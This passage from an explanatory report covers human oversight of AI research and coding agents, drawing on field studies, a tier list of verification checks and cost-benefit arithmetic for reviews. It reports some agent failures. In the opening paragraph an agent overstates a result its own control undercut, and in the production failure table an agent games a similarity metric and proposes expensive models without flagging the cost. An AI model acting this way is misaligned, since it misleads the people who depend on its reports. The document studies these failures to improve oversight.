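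| Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder | Only the final paper and web search | Gave average scores of 5.4 and 4.1 out of 10 |
| People | | Have not evaluated the papers yet, though Fujimura plans this |

The rerun is a useful check, but it used the agent's own code, so a mistake in that code would have produced the same wrong number twice. The most serious problems Claude raised were about interpretation. One study tested whether numerical summaries of satellite images help match wetlands with similar water conditions. The agent had shuffled the summaries as a control, and the shuffled ones helped as much as the real ones. The agent still reported the improvement in its draft abstract, ignoring a rule it had written for this situation before it saw the results. After the review, the agent changed the conclusion to say that it had not established a benefit.

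Agents completed five papers in five attempts, which is good evidence that they can carry out a computational study unaided, at least when they can pick a feasible question. It is much weaker evidence that the papers are correct or worth reading. Of the 20 external AI reviews, 19 described the main answer as partly predictable from the study's design. The experts in the shadow evaluations had also objected more to the research design than to the code. The system also took human effort to prepare, since Fujimura revised its instructions over 13 development runs.

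### What people still did in production

Scored optimization is also harder to run without human oversight when runs are expensive and a single number can't capture the goal. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026) used Karpathy's autoresearch method for twelve weeks on two parts of Amazon's book recommendations, running more than 220 experiments in total. One represents each book as a list of numbers, so that books a customer might buy next are close together. The other sorts books into nested groups of similar titles.

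The agents did well on both systems. For the first, an engineer had spent four weeks building a version whose six nearest books included the customer's next purchase 3.79% of the time. The agents raised this to an average of 6.18% over eleven test dates. They also found that only about 17% of the books had enough purchase data to be included and, without being asked, designed a way to place the rest using their text. For the second system, the agent nearly doubled the score for similarity within groups, from 0.348 to 0.691. The score reached 0.735 only after a researcher changed the kind of data used.

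Chandran and colleagues describe five recurring failures.

| Failure | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure faults | Eleven experiments in a row failed because the evaluator ran out of time | A person intervened |
| Lost memory | The agent retried a training length at least six times, although its instructions said it had failed | Written records made repeats rarer but didn't stop them |
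| Stagnation | Five experiments in a row made no meaningful difference | A person changed the data in one system, and a critic agent suggested a new direction in the other |
| Disregard for cost | The agent proposed a model that needed far more memory, without flagging the expense | Another agent checked the code before each long run |
| Fixation on the metric | The agent raised the similarity score by splitting books into groups so small that many held one title | People added a constraint and a further measure |

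Other agents took over part of the supervision here. On its first use, the code-checking agent corrected 14 faults, one of which would have made a job meant for eight GPUs run on one for over ten hours. But no agent questioned the metric. None of the book-grouping system's 15 runs met all three targets for usable groups, and a person eventually dealt with the conflict outside the model. Both systems belong to one company, and the scores come from stored data rather than live customers. The comparison between versions with and without each helper agent wasn't randomized, so some of the improvement may have come from more attempts.

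Google DeepMind's own figures also suggest frequent human involvement. In October 2026 the company reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). One instruction might count as steering, so the figure doesn't show how much time people spent. In November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements can be true, because an agent can save a lot of work and still need direction on most changes.

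### How people oversee agents in practice

Developers' habits give some idea of how oversight works under time pressure. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers set limits before the agent started, agreed on plans with it, and reviewed its output afterward. They rarely watched it work, partly because they had divided the job into small tasks that finished quickly.

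How closely they reviewed the code depended on what it was for. One developer who worked on a large shared system read and approved every line, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes meant only for demonstrations. Many also relied on four shortcuts:

- They treated a good plan as evidence of good code. Zhou and colleagues found plans that called for expert ratings and code that counted keywords.
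- They accepted code because it passed its tests. METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of such patches. The tests are even weaker evidence if the agent wrote them too, as Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out, because a person then has to check whether the tests capture what was wanted.
- They skimmed the output, the agent's explanations or its summary of changes for anything odd.
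- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. One developer shipped a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that they "looked legit".

The last shortcut is probably the most dangerous in research, because reviewers end up checking least carefully the parts they know least about. Another developer gave two agents the same task and felt more confident when they agreed. Ding and colleagues warn that the agents may agree only because their models have something in common, such as similar training data.

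Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks. The interviews show which shortcuts people take, but not how many faults go unnoticed as a result.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) has much more data, though less detail about what people were thinking. It covers almost 18,000 sessions, up to September 2026, from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. In the sessions with Claude Code, the most common agent, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. Including interruptions, the figure was 50.2%. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

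This doesn't mean that half of the agents' work was wrong, since a language model labeled the messages, some corrections were matters of taste, and most sessions seem to have ended well. The figure also leaves out faults that users didn't notice. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the user kept. That code introduced 0.47 possible security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when the person and the agent both contributed and 0.12 when the person wrote it all. Users pushed back about as often in all three kinds of session. They may have been objecting to problems they could see when the program ran, which usually don't include security flaws. The comparison doesn't prove that less human involvement caused the flaws, because the projects people hand over entirely to agents may differ from the others.

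The low rate of questions from agents is another reason to write stopping points into the plan.

### Matching the review to the available check

Ding and colleagues rank checks in eight tiers, which can help a specialist decide where to look. The table also lists what each check leaves for a person to judge.

| Tier | Check | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proof checker | Whether the formal statement means what the researcher intended |
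| 2 | Executable tests | Whether the tests cover the cases that matter |
| 3 | Simulator or physical instrument | What the simulator omits, or whether the measurement is valid |
| 4 | Cited sources | Whether the sources support the conclusion |
| 5 | Learned or indirect score | Whether a higher score still means better work |
| 6 | Human expert | Whether the expert saw the right evidence, and how much experts miss |
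| 7 | Agreement between agents, or logs alone | Whether anything independent supports the claim |
| 8 | A model's own opinion | Almost everything |

The tiers apply to individual claims, so one project can span several. In the routing project, tests can establish that every request finishes exactly once on the recorded traffic. If the simulator models memory, it supports the claim that the new rule is 30% faster. Experts have to judge whether the rule would help other companies, unless someone tests it on those companies' servers. Ding and colleagues warn that a strong check on one claim can make the others look better supported than they are. A specialist who sees a long list of passed tests should therefore ask which claims they address and spend most of the review on the other claims.

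A specialist can sometimes switch to a stronger way of checking a claim, which may be a better use of time than reading more code. If the specialist spends an afternoon writing a test that fills the servers' memory, the test can check every later version of the rule, while an afternoon of reading covers only the current version.

Human review also depends on what the reviewer can see. Ding and colleagues describe an experiment in which people guided a coding agent by looking only at its output. The agent never completed a full task, because the faults were in the program's internal state and the output didn't reveal their cause. It made progress again once reviewers could base their feedback on the code. A specialist who checks a plot without reading the script would probably have similar trouble identifying the cause of an error.

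### When a review pays

Once the specialist knows what is left to check, a simple rule can help decide whether checking it is worth the time. Let $p$ be the chance that the work contains a serious fault, $d$ the share of such faults that the reviewer would catch, $L$ the cost if nobody catches the fault, and $c$ the cost of the review. The review pays, on average, when

$$p \times d \times L > c.$$

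Suppose there is a 30% chance of a serious fault in the routing code, and the specialist would catch 60% of such faults. A missed fault would waste 40 hours of work, and the review takes 3 hours. The expected saving is

$$0.3 \times 0.6 \times 40 = 7.2 \text{ hours},$$

so the review saves 4.2 hours more than it costs. The table shows how far each value could move, with the others unchanged, before the review stopped paying.

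| Value | At the start | The review stops paying | A typical reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious fault, $p$ | 0.3 | Below 0.125 | The code only has to match a trusted program's output |
| Share caught, $d$ | 0.6 | Below 0.25 | The reviewer is tired or doesn't know the field |
| Cost if missed, $L$ | 40 hours | Below 16.7 hours | A cheap experiment will soon test the result anyway |
| Cost of the review, $c$ | 3 hours | Above 7.2 hours | The code is long and tangled |

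The loss from a missed fault, $L$, varies most. If a fault would waste 400 hours of work by other groups that build on the result, review is worthwhile even when the chance of a fault is only 2%, since it saves an average of 0.02 × 0.6 × 400 = 4.8 hours. For a discarded prototype, $L$ may be close to zero. The rule compares averages, so it isn't enough where a single fault could do irreversible harm, for example in code that sets a drug dose.

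People can rarely state $p$ and $d$ confidently, but they can measure the product $p \times d$, which is the share of reviews that find a serious fault. If 9 of a group's last 50 reviews found one, then $p \times d$ is about 0.18, as in the example. A low share could mean that the code is good, in which case the group can review less, or that the reviewers miss most faults, in which case it needs better reviewers. In Ho's log of Aether.jl, 45% of sessions needed correction during code review, but many of those corrections concerned naming or structure, so the share with serious faults was probably lower.

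Running an automated check first can reduce the time that a specialist review saves, by an amount that depends on which faults the check finds. Suppose an AI reviewer catches half of the serious faults, so that $p$ falls from 0.3 to 0.15. If the specialist is just as good at finding the remaining faults, a review still saves 0.15 × 0.6 × 40 = 3.6 hours and is barely worth doing. But suppose the specialist would also have caught everything the AI caught. The specialist alone would have found 18 faults per 100 projects, and the AI has already found 15 of them. The review finds only the other 3, which saves 0.03 × 40 = 1.2 hours per project, less than the review takes. In that case, the specialist should look for the kinds of fault that the AI tends to miss.

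The same arithmetic explains why Chandran and colleagues checked code in advance for one system but not the other. In the first, experiments took 9 to 19 hours each, and infrastructure faults spoiled 18% of them. A half-hour check that caught half of those faults would save an average of 0.18 × 0.5 × 14 = 1.26 hours on a typical 14-hour experiment, more than the time the check takes. In the other system, an experiment took about half an hour, so even at the 37% failure rate of its worst run, the same check would save only about five and a half minutes on average. There, the researchers let experiments fail and had the program return automatically to the last good version.

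### Tired reviewers and scarce specialists

The rule treats $d$ as fixed, but a reviewer who has read agent-written code all day will probably catch fewer errors. If $d$ falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the review in the example saves only 3.6 hours, and at 0.2 it saves 2.4 hours, which is less than the review takes. The specialist would do better to review fewer projects carefully than to skim them all.

Agents give reviewers more to read. Wang and colleagues found that agents' patches are consistently longer than human-written solutions to the same problems. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they felt they had to reread everything after each correction, because the agent might have changed other parts of the code. Three full readings of the routing code would take nine hours, more than the 7.2 hours that the review is expected to save. If the agent may edit only the files named in the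 request, and a program confirms that nothing else has changed, the second and third readings might take an hour each, for a total of five hours.

When there isn't time for every worthwhile review, the specialist should start with those that save the most per hour. Suppose three reviews in the routing project look for different faults:

| Review | $p$ | $d$ | $L$, hours | $c$, hours | Expected saving, hours | Saving per hour of review |
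|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | 0.4 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| The simulator's treatment of memory | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40 | 3 | 7.2 | 2.4 |
| Every line of the code | 0.2 | 0.5 | 60 | 5 | 6.0 | 1.2 |

All three reviews are worth doing, but together they take 8.5 hours. A specialist with four hours should review the plan and the simulator, and leave the line-by-line reading to AI tools or a less specialized colleague. Even in this example, the short plan review doesn't replace the others, because it can't show whether the agent followed the plan.

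A group can measure how much its reviewers catch by planting known faults in copies of old projects. If a reviewer finds 6 of 10, the best estimate of $d$ is 0.6, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.26 to 0.88. The lower end is just above 0.25, the point at which the example review stops being worthwhile, so ten faults are enough to reveal a very poor review process but too few to fine-tune a good one. The group should also record what the reviewer opened and ran because, as Ding and colleagues note, a bare "accepted" looks the same whether someone examined the work or approved it without checking.

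If reviews keep finding nothing, the group can eventually cut back. After $n$ reviews with no serious fault, the 95% upper limit on the share of reviews that would find one is roughly $3/n$. With $L$ at 40 hours and $c$ at 3, a group would need more than 40 clean reviews before it could be fairly confident that routine review was no longer worth the time. It could then review one in ten projects, chosen at random, to notice eventually if the faults came back. The count should start again when the agent or the type of work changes. That could happen often, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are growing quickly and getting harder to measure.
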